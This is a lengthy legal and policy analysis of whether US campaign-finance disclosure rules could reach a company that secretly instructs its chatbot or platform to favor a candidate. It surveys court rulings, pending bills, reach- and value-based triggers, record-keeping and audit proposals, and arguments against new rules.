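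In an older case, *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that a speaker with hardly any budget could remain anonymous. Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 after she handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them without her name. The Court had suggested in *Bellotti* that a state could require corporate advertising to identify its source, but it distinguished McIntyre from corporations. The example company is much closer to the corporations in *Bellotti* than to McIntyre.

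### A church's photocopier in Montana

In 2004, a member of Canyon Ferry Road Baptist Church in East Helena, Montana, used the church's copier and her own paper to make fewer than 50 copies of a petition for a ballot measure to define marriage as between one man and one woman. She left about 20 copies in the foyer, and the pastor urged the 93 people at a Sunday evening event to sign.

Montana's campaign regulator decided the church had become an "incidental committee" and had to file reports. State law set no minimum, so any help that counted as an expenditure required a report, however little it was worth. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the church in *Canyon Ferry Road v. Unsworth* (Canby, 2009), for two reasons.

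One of the court's reasons was that the rule was too vague to apply to some of what the church had done. People can tell that they have provided a service if it cost them something or has a market price. The pastor's remarks and the space in the foyer met neither condition, because the church would have had the same maintenance costs anyway and did not sell endorsements or rent out its foyer. The photocopying qualified because it caused slight wear to the machine and a copy shop would have charged for it.

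The court's other reason, which also applied to the photocopying, was that voters would learn very little about a measure's financial backers from a report that a church had once lent its copier. As the amount approaches zero, Canby wrote, "financial sponsorship fades into support and then into mere sympathy". Yet the church would have to complete the same forms as a group that had spent much more.

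The court limited its ruling to a one-time, in-kind contribution of minimal value to a ballot measure. It expressed no view on candidate elections or gifts of money, and did not say how large an in-kind contribution must be before a state can require a report. In *National Association for Gun Rights v. Murry* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana upheld the state's rules for incidental committees against another group's challenge. The judge found that the public's right to know who finances campaigns "vastly outweighs the minimal burden".

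### Other rulings on low thresholds

Other appeals courts have reached different results at similar amounts:

- In *Sampson v. Buescher* (2010), the Tenth Circuit ruled for Colorado residents who opposed their neighborhood's annexation to a nearby town. Apart from legal fees, they had raised less than $1,000, but the state's rules applied from $200. Their lawyer cost more than their campaign.
- In *Coalition for Secular Government v. Williams* (2016), the same court ruled for a small Colorado group that planned to spend about $3,500.
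- In *Worley v. Florida Secretary of State* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit upheld Florida's $500 threshold. Four people who wanted to spend $600 on radio advertisements had challenged it.
- In *Justice v. Hosemann* (2014), the Fifth Circuit upheld Mississippi's $200 threshold as a general rule, though a small group with better evidence might still win an exception.

Courts have not agreed on a dollar amount below which requiring disclosure is unconstitutional. In both Colorado cases, the judges compared the amount at stake with the work of registering and filing repeated reports. A law with a low threshold is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge if it requires less paperwork.

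A small contribution can also be informative because of who made it. In *Canyon Ferry*, Canby acknowledged an earlier First Circuit ruling, which had said that both the contributor's identity and the amount send a signal. Voters might learn much more from finding out that their chatbot's owner had taken a side than from a stranger's $50 gift.

### Whether the burden argument helps a large company

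The example company could argue that its $250 in computing is as trivial as the church's photocopies. If disclosure cost the company $5,000 in legal advice and staff time, it would spend 20 times as much on disclosure as on computing. That burden looks excessive under the comparison the Tenth Circuit made in *Sampson*.

The comparison changes if a court counts the audience. For the church, $5,000 would be about $54 for each person who heard the pastor, but it would be half a cent per person if the company's chatbot discussed the race with a million people. The company also has lawyers and keeps records of the chatbot's conversations. Judge John Noonan, who agreed with the ruling for the church, wrote that the burden of reporting might be slight "for a large enterprise" but more than slight for a congregation with a part-time secretary.

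The vagueness argument would not help the company much either, because its computing has a known cost and its engineer spent time on the instruction instead of other work. A platform that changed its ranking at no added cost would have a better argument, unless it also sold promoted posts, which would give the boost a market price. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by basing the disclosure duty on something the company can count, such as the number of users who received the slanted answers.

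But Canby's account of Montana's interest would help the company, because he described the law as a way to tell voters who was paying to support a measure, not who merely agreed with it. Voters would learn little about financial support from a report of $250 in computing. A legislature would probably need a different interest to justify a rule for the company, such as telling users whose political position they are hearing. *Citizens United* and *Bellotti* offer some support for this, since both treat knowing the source of a corporation's message as useful to voters, but neither case involved a speaker that had spent almost nothing.

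A rule limited to very large companies could also be challenged for singling them out. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink, partly because an exemption meant that only a few large newspapers paid it. A chatbot company could argue that a high user threshold has a similar effect. The state could reply that the threshold is meant to spare small speakers, but it would need to explain how it chose the number.

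### Newspapers and political advertising in Maryland

After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, Maryland passed a law in 2018 on online political advertising. *Maryland Disclosure Requirements for Online Political Ads Violates the First Amendment* (2019), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that websites selling these ads had to publish the buyer's identity, who controlled the buyer and the amount paid, and keep the information for a year after the election. The Washington Post and other newspapers sued.

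In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit blocked Maryland from enforcing its disclosure law for online political ads against the news publishers that had sued. According to Justia's page on the case, the judges thought Maryland's aims were important but its methods were too indirect and burdensome. They did not decide whether strict or exacting scrutiny applied, because they thought the law failed both.

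The judges were especially concerned that Maryland had imposed duties on publishers instead of the people who bought the advertisements. A candidate who has to disclose spending still wants to win and so has a reason to keep spending, but a website can avoid the duties by no longer selling political advertisements. JURIST's *Federal appeals court finds Maryland law regulating online political ads* (2019) reports that Google had already stopped selling them in Maryland. The law also covered only paid advertising, although the Russian operatives had relied mostly on free posts.

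The Brennan Center, which supports campaign disclosure, had argued that sellers of political advertising should not get more protection than others who have to disclose. It also argued that a media company has no special claim when it is not acting as the press.

The example company would find it hard to rely on *McManus*. It is promoting its own candidate, so a disclosure duty would fall on the speaker. The company might avoid the duty by removing the instruction, but that would not deprive any other candidate of advertising space. It could still object that the state had discouraged its own political speech, which the First Amendment also protects.

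### Washington State's case against Meta

Washington successfully defended a similar law in court. Companies that carry political advertising there must let anyone inspect records of it. Since 2018, state rules have required digital platforms' records to show how many times an advertisement appeared and which audiences it targeted and reached, if the platforms collect that information. Three people made 12 requests to Meta for such records, and Meta does not dispute that its responses broke the law.

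In 2022, a trial court counted 822 violations and imposed the maximum of $10,000 for each. It found that Meta had acted intentionally, so it tripled the total to $24.66 million. With $10.5 million in legal costs, Meta owed about $35 million. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026) describes the penalty as probably the largest for campaign-finance violations in American history.

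On June 18, 2026, the Washington Supreme Court upheld the judgment against Meta in *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Six of the nine justices agreed that Meta was liable, but they disagreed about which test to apply. Three applied exacting scrutiny, while three applied a more lenient test because they considered Meta's dealings with advertisers commercial speech. The other three justices would have sent the case back to establish more facts about Meta's First Amendment claim.

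Justice G. Helen Whitener, writing for the three justices who applied exacting scrutiny, noted that only Meta had all the information about how it targeted advertisements. Meta already collected the information the state wanted. An expert for the state estimated that adding Washington's requirements to Meta's public advertising library would cost about $200,000. After two years of exchanging evidence, Meta had not provided its own estimate, and its lawyer conceded in court that it could comply.

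Meta relied on *McManus* and said the law had left it no sensible choice but to ban political advertising in Washington. Whitener answered that the Fourth Circuit had limited its ruling to news outlets, and that Meta had chosen to impose the ban itself. She also rejected a suggestion that the state could require only a "political" label, because that would not tell users who was behind an advertisement or why they were seeing it.

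Meta told MediaPost that it was disappointed and was evaluating the decision. The law covers companies that carry political advertising, so it would not clearly apply to the example company's own answers. But Whitener accepted that information about an advertisement's reach and targeting helps voters, and a chatbot company could supply similar information even when no one had paid.

### Ranking as expression

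In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), technology trade groups challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that platforms engage in expression when they select and rank posts by their own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles, and that a state may not change that selection just because it wants a different balance of opinions.

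The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to what users do. Stanger and Schneier (2026) point out in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners hand decisions about content to an AI tool. They argue that ranking posts by predicted engagement is not an editorial standard, so *Moody* should not protect it.

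On August 5, 2026, a federal court let California keep enforcing its rules on personalized feeds, which are meant to protect children from social media addiction (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). TikTok, Meta and Google had argued that the rules violated their own and their users' free speech rights. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticized the decision for protecting a platform's choice to block posts but not its choice to recommend them.

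If a platform's engineer doubled the score of every post praising Jones, *Moody* would probably protect the change as speech, because executives had chosen that result. A state probably couldn't forbid it but might still be able to require disclosure, since *Citizens United* upheld disclosure requirements for advertisements that were also protected speech.

The kind of information the state required would matter. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the law made companies state opinions on controversial subjects. A company required to disclose that it had promoted Jones, on which dates and to how many people, would be reporting facts that are easier to verify.

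### Whether chatbot answers are protected speech

No appeals court has settled this question. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered it in May 2025 in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with the company's chatbot for months, killed himself. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, partly on free speech grounds.

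Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025), she wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) qualified as speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision. *The Listener’s First Amendment* contrasts her decision with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a court applied ordinary defamation law to a chatbot's answer, as if a publisher had written it.

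AI companies have continued to invoke the First Amendment in court. Stanger and Schneier report that in spring 2026, xAI told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building Grok was expressive and that Grok's answers were protected speech. In October, OpenAI was still relying on the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

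Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot answers are protected. The digital rights group EFF warns that without any protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. Stanger and Schneier reply that words nobody chose are a product, and that the usual remedy of answering bad speech with more speech assumes that speaking is costly. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at a September panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), saying that only some of what developers do is expressive.

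The example company has a strong claim to protection because its executives chose the message. But to make that claim in court, it would have to admit that the instruction expressed their political position, which would undermine a defense under the FEC's commercial-purpose test. Saying instead that the chatbot had picked up its preference from training data would strengthen that defense but weaken the claim that anyone at the company was speaking.

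### The 2026 ruling on party spending

Federal law used to limit how much a political party could spend in coordination with its candidates. In 2026, the limit for a national party committee ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million per Senate candidate, depending on the state. On June 30, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down these limits by six votes to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), overruling a 2001 decision that had upheld them.

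Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent *quid pro quo* corruption (an exchange of money for an official act) or its appearance. A candidate's general gratitude does not justify a restriction. The government also may not restrict spending to reduce one group's influence or to give candidates a more equal chance. Kavanaugh thought that disclosure, limits on individual donations, and rules against routing money to a chosen candidate through a party together addressed the risk of corruption.

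Kavanaugh described disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to banning speech and said the internet has made it more effective. Sandstrom, a former FEC commissioner, and Freed read the decision as strong support for disclosure in *The Supreme Court Reaffirms Its Embrace of Political Disclosure* (2026). But the case was not about disclosure, so the Court did not decide whether Congress could require it from someone who spends almost nothing.

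Justice Elena Kagan dissented, warning that a party could now serve as "an alternative checking account for a campaign", according to Ballotpedia. A donor could give a party up to half a million dollars to pay a candidate's bills, compared with $7,000 to the candidate directly.

The decision did not make it legal for the example company to give Jones free services. The National Law Review notes that a footnote limited the ruling to parties and did not address outside groups. Kavanaugh's reasoning also relied on the close relationship between parties and their candidates, which a software company does not have. Covington expects challenges to the limits on direct contributions from parties to candidates and to the ban on government contractors funding super PACs.

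The corporate contribution ban could eventually face a challenge too. The Supreme Court upheld it in *FEC v. Beaumont* (2003) by deferring to Congress in a way it has now rejected for party spending. The government would still have a better argument for this ban, because a corporation's gift goes directly to a candidate and could be payment for a favor.

If courts weakened the ban, the law would have to rely more on disclosure. Parties must report what they spend in coordination with their candidates, so voters can find out about that spending. But under the FEC's reasoning in the Musk–Trump case, Jones's staff could help write the example company's answers without creating a contribution for anyone to report.

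### Designing a rule that could survive

These rulings suggest that some versions of a disclosure rule for platform owners would be much easier to defend than others:

| Choice | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | A company promoting its own political position | An individual, or a newspaper carrying someone else's advertisement |
| Trigger | A large audience that the company can count | Any help that turns out to be valuable |
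| Information | Sponsor, candidate, dates and number of people reached | The company's opinion of whether its product is biased |
| Paperwork | A short notice and a report from existing records | Continuing registration as a political committee |
| Purpose | Telling users who chose the message | Reducing the company's influence |

A notice in the chatbot would help users more than a report they might never read, but it would also intrude more on the company's speech. The notice's size could matter in court. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), the Ninth Circuit blocked a health warning that had to fill 20 percent of certain soda advertisements, partly because the city's own evidence suggested a smaller warning would work. A line at the bottom of the screen would be legally safer than a paragraph before every answer.

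Lawmakers would also need evidence that the rule was necessary. The persuasion experiments could help, especially those in which users did not know that a chatbot was meant to change their minds. A company would cite the eight-week trial, in which hidden persuasion had little effect. Records of a real company slanting its chatbot before an election would be much stronger evidence, but a state may not be able to get them without a disclosure law.

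A rule that covered accidental bias would be especially hard to defend. A company can't report a slant it doesn't know about and, like the church, would learn only afterwards that it should have filed. Limiting the duty to deliberate instructions would give companies fair warning, but the state would have to prove that someone gave such an instruction.

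## American proposals for a different trigger

Members of Congress have introduced campaign disclosure bills in every Congress since 2010. Nearly all would apply only when someone pays, so the example company could keep its instruction secret under most of them. A disclosure duty could instead begin when a message is worth a certain amount or reaches a certain number of people, but these ideas appear mainly in scholars' articles and in laws written for other purposes.

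### More kinds of payment

The best-known bill on online advertising is the Honest Ads Act, which senators first introduced in the 2017–2018 Congress, according to Roll Call's *Graham, Klobuchar introduce internet ads bill to boost transparency* (2019). Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Mark Warner and Republican Lindsey Graham introduced the latest version, the U.S. Senate's *Honest Ads Act* (2023). Center for American Progress' *Honest Ads Act Would Help Curb Foreign Influence in Elections* lists Democrat Derek Kilmer and Republican Mike Gallagher as its House sponsors.

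The bill would extend the rules on electioneering communications to messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on large online platforms. A platform that sells political advertising and has at least 50 million monthly American users would have to keep a public file on anyone who buys more than $500 of political advertising in a year. The file would include a copy of each advertisement, its cost and dates, a description of its audience and the number of views. The platform would also have to show the sponsor's name with the advertisement, even after users share it.

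None of this would affect the example company. The company sells no political advertising, so the bill would not treat it as an online platform no matter how many users it had. The bill also defines a sponsor as the person who purchases an advertisement, and nobody purchases the chatbot's answers.

Two provisions might even help the company. The bill directs the FEC to define paid internet messages but forbids it to include messages that cost only "internal resources, such as employee compensation", so the FEC could not decide that an engineer's salary made the chatbot's answers a paid message. The bill also extends the press exemption to commentary distributed through any digital "platform" that no party or candidate owns or controls, and the company would probably argue that "Vote for Jones" is commentary.

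The drafters also told the FEC's chairman to recommend ways to make political advertisements "distributed online for free" more transparent, so they knew that the bill left these out. A critic could object that a bill prompted by Russian interference should not leave free posts for later, but the sponsors state in their findings that foreign operatives use paid advertisements to test messages and recruit audiences for the free posts that follow.

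ProPublica's page *Honest Ads Act* (2023) lists no action after the bill went to committee on February 16, 2023. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025, and its sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced it.

The DISCLOSE Act mainly targets secret donors. The version introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) in March would require corporations and other organizations to report within 24 hours of spending more than $10,000 on campaigns in an election cycle, and to name large donors. The example company has subscribers instead of donors, and the bill exempts money from ordinary commercial transactions. At one cent per conversation, the company could hold a million conversations before it had to report, even if all its computing costs counted as campaign spending. Under another section, the bill would not impose internet disclaimer duties on anyone who does not already have them.

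The company's chief executive would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the reported spending was not coordinated with a candidate, but only if the company's costs counted as campaign spending and exceeded $10,000. An executive who had asked Jones's staff for wording could not truthfully sign that certification.

Opponents of donor disclosure worry about harassment. The bill would let people stay anonymous if they had specific evidence of serious threats or reprisals, but not if they feared only criticism. All 47 senators who caucus with the Democrats and 139 House Democrats sponsored it, according to *Pappas, Whitehouse Reintroduce Updated DISCLOSE Act to End Corrupting Influence* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Chris Pappas. Every Republican senator present voted against earlier versions in 2012 and 2022. The U.S. Senate record shows no action on the bill since its introduction,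 and the bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

The 2026 version also covers payments to influencers. Weber (2026), in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*, points out that 37 percent of adults under 30 regularly get news from influencers and cannot tell when a campaign has bought a post. Campaign Legal Center, in *Campaign Finance Regulations Must Address Influencers and Streaming Platforms to Protect Voters*, notes that a political advertisement shown during "Dancing with the Stars" is sure to carry a disclaimer on ABC but not on Disney+. These are sensible fixes to the rules on paid messages, but they would not cover a company that uses its own product.

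### Charging a company's reach at advertising prices

Lawmakers could instead use *imputed value*, where a regulator would treat a company's own political message as if the company had bought the space from itself at the rate it charges advertisers. German party law values free help in a similar way, and LobbyControl wants to apply that law to X. No bill before Congress appears to do this for platforms. When a website gives a campaign free advertising space, the FEC already values it at the normal charge, so an American version would extend that method to messages a company sends on its own.

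Suppose a social platform sells advertising at $10 per thousand views. Its engineers raise the ranking of posts that praise Jones, and users see those posts ten million times. At that price the views are worth $100,000, ten times the amount that triggers a 48-hour report, although the change cost the platform nothing. The value of the views would reach the $250 threshold after 25,000 views.

However, many people would have seen some of those posts anyway. If the posts would have drawn six million views without the change, the change added only four million, worth $40,000. A regulator could not observe that baseline, but the platform could estimate it by keeping the old ranking for a small random group of users. Platforms often test product changes this way, so they could reasonably do the same for political ones.

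A chatbot that sells no political advertising has no obvious price to use. The possibilities give very different values for a million conversations:

| Price the regulator might use | Value of a million conversations |
|---|---|
| $10 per thousand views, counting each conversation once | $10,000 |
| $10 per thousand views, counting each of seven answers | $70,000 |
| Five cents, the price of computing from a cloud company | $50,000 |
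| $3.68, a campaign's cost to recruit and talk with one person | $3.68 million |

At $10 per thousand views, one view is worth one cent, the same amount the example company is assumed to pay for the computing behind a whole conversation. That advertising rate would make almost no difference to the company's total unless each answer counted separately. Yet a personal conversation seems worth more than a banner someone scrolls past, and the experiments with campaign videos do not show how much more. The company might fairly object to the last row, because it consists mostly of recruitment costs that the company does not have.

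Lawmakers could avoid an argument over each case by writing a standard price into the law, such as 25 cents per political conversation. That figure would be arbitrary, but so were the dollar thresholds the Supreme Court accepted in *Buckley*. A standard price is easier to defend for reporting than for a ban on contributions, where a few cents could decide whether someone had broken the law.

Imputed value also works badly when a platform hurts a candidate. In July 2024, X suspended the account of White Dudes for Harris after the group had raised more than $4 million at an online event, but soon restored it. If X had kept the account suspended to help Trump, nobody could have known how much more the group would have raised. Advertising rates can be used to estimate the value of exposure, but X has no published price for suspending an account.

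### Counting people instead of dollars

If the disclosure duty depended on reach, lawmakers would not have to choose a price. They could apply the 50,000-person minimum for electioneering communications to any company that promotes a candidate through its own product, whether or not it pays anyone.

The example company has 1.5 million users in Jones's state, so it would reach 50,000 people once its chatbot had discussed the race with one user in 30. At one cent each, those conversations would cost $500. The company would then add a notice to the chatbot's answers and file a report giving the dates, the candidate and the number of people reached.

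The law should count people rather than messages, because someone who asks about Jones six times is still one voter. It should count only people with whom the chatbot discussed the race while the instruction was in force. The Honest Ads Act lets platforms treat nearly identical advertisements as one, but a chatbot's answers can differ in every sentence. Grouping the answers by the instruction that produced them would make more sense.

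The company could check a random sample instead of reading every conversation. Suppose its users in the state hold 20 million conversations in a month, and it checks 10,000. If 3 percent of those concern the race, the estimated total is 600,000, with a margin of error of about 67,000. Even if the average person had six such conversations, roughly 100,000 people would have heard about Jones from the chatbot, twice the threshold. The company could report only the total, so that no official would learn who had asked what.

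A fixed number of people reached is a poor trigger for some elections. A campaign in a town with 20,000 voters could never reach 50,000 people, so a state might use a share of registered voters for local races.

Exempting people who are simply popular is harder. When Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris in September 2024, she had about 283 million followers on Instagram. A rule that counted only readers would cover her, along with any teacher whose post spread unexpectedly. Lawmakers could limit the disclosure duty to whoever controls the service that delivers the message. Swift would then be exempt because she does not control Instagram. Elon Musk's personal endorsement would also be exempt, but the rule would cover a decision by X to push it into more people's feeds.

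That limit would still cover a writer with a popular newsletter on her own website, unless the law also set a minimum size for the service. California's 2018 law on bots defines an online platform as having at least 10 million monthly American users, and the Honest Ads Act uses 50 million. Either minimum would exclude nearly every blogger, although a high minimum lets opponents argue that the state is singling out a few speakers.

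In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, platform law scholar Daphne Keller examines the common argument that platforms should answer for what they amplify, even if they are not responsible for what users post. She explains that this idea is hard to turn into law because courts may treat limits on a lawful post's reach much like limits on the post itself. A California bill from the 2021–2022 session faced that risk. According to LegiPlex's summary, it would have prohibited amplifying certain content and let people who had seen or heard it sue.

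*Amplified Speech*, in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that carefully drafted rules on amplification should survive in court. It contrasts a protester whose jacket insults the oil industry with a chief executive who pays a consultant $100,000 to place advertisements about a pipeline. Current law protects both equally. The example involves paid advertising, so it does not settle how to treat free amplification. But a disclosure rule triggered by reach would restrict a company less than a ban would, since the company could keep promoting Jones under its own name.

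### Labels for bots and AI content

California already regulates some persuasion based on the tool used to deliver it. Its 2018 bot law, written by state senator Robert Hertzberg, took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate with a person in California with the intent to mislead them into thinking it is human and to deceive them about the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Users who clearly disclose that the account is a bot are not liable. The law can apply even when no money is spent.

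Like the AI labels proposed in Canada, this law would do little about the example company, which could comply with the words "I am an AI" without mentioning Jones.

Critics feared that the bot law would expose people who had good reasons to stay anonymous. An early draft would have made platforms investigate and remove suspected bots, and the digital rights group EFF warned that people could use such a system to silence human opponents. Hertzberg removed that part. The final law covers only intentional deception, which addresses much of this concern but makes violations hard to prove.

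Many states have since passed laws on AI in political messages. Florida requires a disclaimer when a political advertisement uses generative AI to show a real person doing something that never happened and is intended to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. California requires political committees to label advertisements that AI generated or substantially altered. These laws can help someone who sees a fabricated video of Jones, but Florida's would not apply to an honest-looking comparison of two candidates.

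Labels can also interfere with speech. A separate California law from 2024 restricted deceptive election content and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. A federal judge found that a label of the required size would have filled the video's entire screen. The judge blocked most of the law before the 2024 election and struck it down in August 2025. A smaller label would have caused less trouble, but the law's main problem was that it tried to regulate the content of political speech.

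The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026), introduced on July 27, concerns AI content that misrepresents who speaks for a campaign. It would not cover the example company either, because the company speaks only for itself.

In *Who's accountable for AI usage in digital campaign ads*, Schneier and Sanders thought that rules on fabricated images missed the bigger change they expected, which was campaigns using chatbots to answer each voter individually. They proposed requiring campaigns to disclose these interactive systems. They argued that a voter might value a neighbor's text message but ignore the same words from a bot. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which already regulates political calls and texts, would enforce this requirement, and Congress would extend the agency's authority to websites and apps.

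Their proposal would cover a chatbot that Jones's campaign rented. To cover the example company, it would have to apply to anyone who instructs a chatbot to promote a candidate and require the notice to name that person. Schneier and Sanders come close to this when they write that "behind every AI is a human who should be held accountable".

### Records, researchers and audits

All of these duties depend on someone knowing that a tilt exists. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, described the problem in a 2014 New Republic article, *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*. On the day of the 2010 midterms, Facebook showed tens of millions of users a link to their polling place, a button to announce that they had voted, and photos of friends who had already clicked it. Researchers estimated that this produced about 340,000 additional votes. Zittrain asked what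 would happen if Facebook showed the reminder only to users who favored its preferred candidate.

Such a reminder would contain no false statement and need not mention a candidate, so neither a label nor a test for express advocacy would catch it. Zittrain proposed treating platforms as *information fiduciaries*, an idea developed by the law professor Jack Balkin. A company that holds sensitive information about people would owe them loyalty, as a doctor or lawyer does, and could not use that information against their interests. Brookings called this "a big ask" for companies that owe much of their success to keeping their methods private. It is also unclear what loyalty would require when a company sincerely believes that Jones would be best for its users.

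A more modest law could require the owner of a large chatbot to preserve every instruction about candidates or elections, with the date and the name of the person who approved it. This would go further than the written descriptions in Mila's proposals for Canada.

The company could publish its instructions or file them with a regulator. Publishing them would let journalists notice a line about Jones before the election, but it could also help people manipulate the chatbot. As a compromise, the company could file a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. The code alone would reveal nothing about the instructions, but an investigator who later obtained them could use it to check whether the company had rewritten them.

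A social platform's record would cover changes to ranking in the months before an election. The platform should also record the effect of each change, for example that Jones's daily views rose from two million to four million while her opponent's stayed at two million. This would give investigators a date and a person to ask, though it would not prove an electoral purpose.

Congress has considered giving researchers access to platforms' data. Senator Chris Coons and others introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021 and again in 2023, building on a proposal by Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford. The bill would have required platforms to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. Congress passed neither version. In 2024, Just Security recommended a similar law covering platforms' recommendation and advertising systems,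 as a way to detect whether a platform's owner was helping a candidate. Thompson (2026) argues for regulation from the companies' side in *The Corporate Case for Platform Transparency*, with a proposal designed around the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

Data access would help with X more than with the example company. Researchers can study public posts without reading anyone's private messages, but conversations with a chatbot may include medical problems and family arguments. Auditors could avoid reading those conversations by questioning the chatbot themselves and comparing its answers with the instructions on file.

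Auditors would also need a standard. To certify that a chatbot was politically neutral, they would have to decide whether equal praise for two candidates is fair when one has just been convicted of fraud. They could more reliably determine whether anyone at the company had instructed the system to favor a candidate. If they checked only written instructions, a determined company might hide its preference in the training data instead, so they would also need to see the records of political training.

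The federal government already asks its own suppliers for something similar. President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" directs agencies to buy only language models whose developers have not intentionally built in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The order is an interesting model for a disclosure law because it applies to a developer's deliberate choices and does not mention the cost of a message. But it covers only models the government buys, so the example company could supply a neutral version to agencies and a tilted one to everyone else.

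### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI prohibits customers from using its models for political campaigning. In *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*, Chiacchiaro describes a chatbot that imitated the voice of Dean Phillips, who challenged President Biden in the 2024 primaries. A super PAC supporting Phillips built the chatbot, which soon went offline for breaking OpenAI's rule. The rule applies only to customers and does not limit what OpenAI itself may do.

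OpenAI's published guidelines for its models state that the assistant should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. In October 2025, the company reported testing its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias. A month later, Anthropic described a different test that gave models matching requests from opposing political positions and compared the quality of the answers. It released the test for others to use. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, as xAI does for Grok.

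These tests are useful for finding accidental bias across many subjects. They could easily miss the example company's instruction, which affects one race in one state for a few weeks, and a company that tests its own chatbot also chooses the questions.

A promise can still have legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission could argue that the example company deceived customers if it advertised its chatbot as neutral while secretly favoring Jones. Schneier and Sanders note that the agency has largely left political campaigns alone because of the First Amendment, but a claim made to sell subscriptions is closer to ordinary advertising. Because of that legal risk, a company might promise less.

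The American Interest's *The Campaign Revolution Will Not Be Televised* (2015) predicted that platforms' terms of service would matter more to campaigns than formal law. That has partly come true, since a company's policy often determines whether a campaign can use its chatbot or buy its advertising. But companies can change their policies whenever they like. X lifted its ban on political advertising before the 2024 election and promised a center where anyone could review promoted political posts, according to International IDEA. Its owner endorsed a candidate less than a year later. The center would have shown what campaigns bought from X, but not how X ranked its owner's posts.

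### The case for no new rule

Some people have good arguments for leaving the law as it is. Cheap persuasion helps candidates with little money. Chiacchiaro describes Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic congressional candidate in Pennsylvania, whose campaign used an AI caller named Ashley that could speak more than 20 languages. A well-funded incumbent might have hired interpreters, but few challengers could. Local candidates have even less money, and many voters do not know that local elections are taking place. Chiacchiaro also cites research suggesting that chatbots could help people understand candidates' positions.

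A rule for companies that promote candidates through their own products would not stop Daniels from using an AI caller, but it could affect her indirectly. If a company feared that an ordinary answer might look like a hidden endorsement, it could block all questions about elections. Voters already know the incumbent's name, so losing an easy source of information would probably hurt the challenger more. Google and Meta reacted similarly to new EU rules, and stopped selling political advertising there rather than comply. Limiting the duty to deliberate instructions would reduce the risk, but a cautious company might block political questions anyway.

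It is also unclear how much influence there is to regulate. In the largest realistic trial, eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved opinion. Before the 2024 election, Just Security knew of no clear case in which the owner of a major platform other than X had deliberately boosted a candidate. Opponents can reasonably ask why thousands of companies should change their records to prevent something that may never happen, especially when users can switch to a rival chatbot and a leaked instruction would badly damage the company.

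The lack of known cases is weak evidence, however, because a successful hidden campaign would leave little for outsiders to find. The eight-week trial also did not measure the effect on users who ask about a race themselves. A size threshold would address the objection about thousands of companies, since only a handful of chatbots have tens of millions of American users. Uncertainty supports a small duty, such as preserving instructions, more than it supports no duty, because preserved instructions would help show whether the problem exists.

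Opponents worry most that officials could abuse their power. An official who can demand a company's political instructions can use that power against a company that criticizes the government. The threat alone might lead a company to change its chatbot's answers. Brazil's consumer agency ordered Google to publish a counter-advertisement, and the Trump administration's order on neutral AI names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "dogma" it opposes. Officials from either party could define neutrality as agreement with them.

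*Social Media and the Appearance of Corruption*, from the conservative think tank AEI, acknowledges that many Americans doubt that social media companies treat users' speech fairly, and that this doubt could undermine trust in government. But it warns that many proposed remedies would burden the companies' First Amendment rights. It prefers modest transparency. The Institute for Free Speech raised a similar concern about the FEC's "promoted for a fee" proposal.

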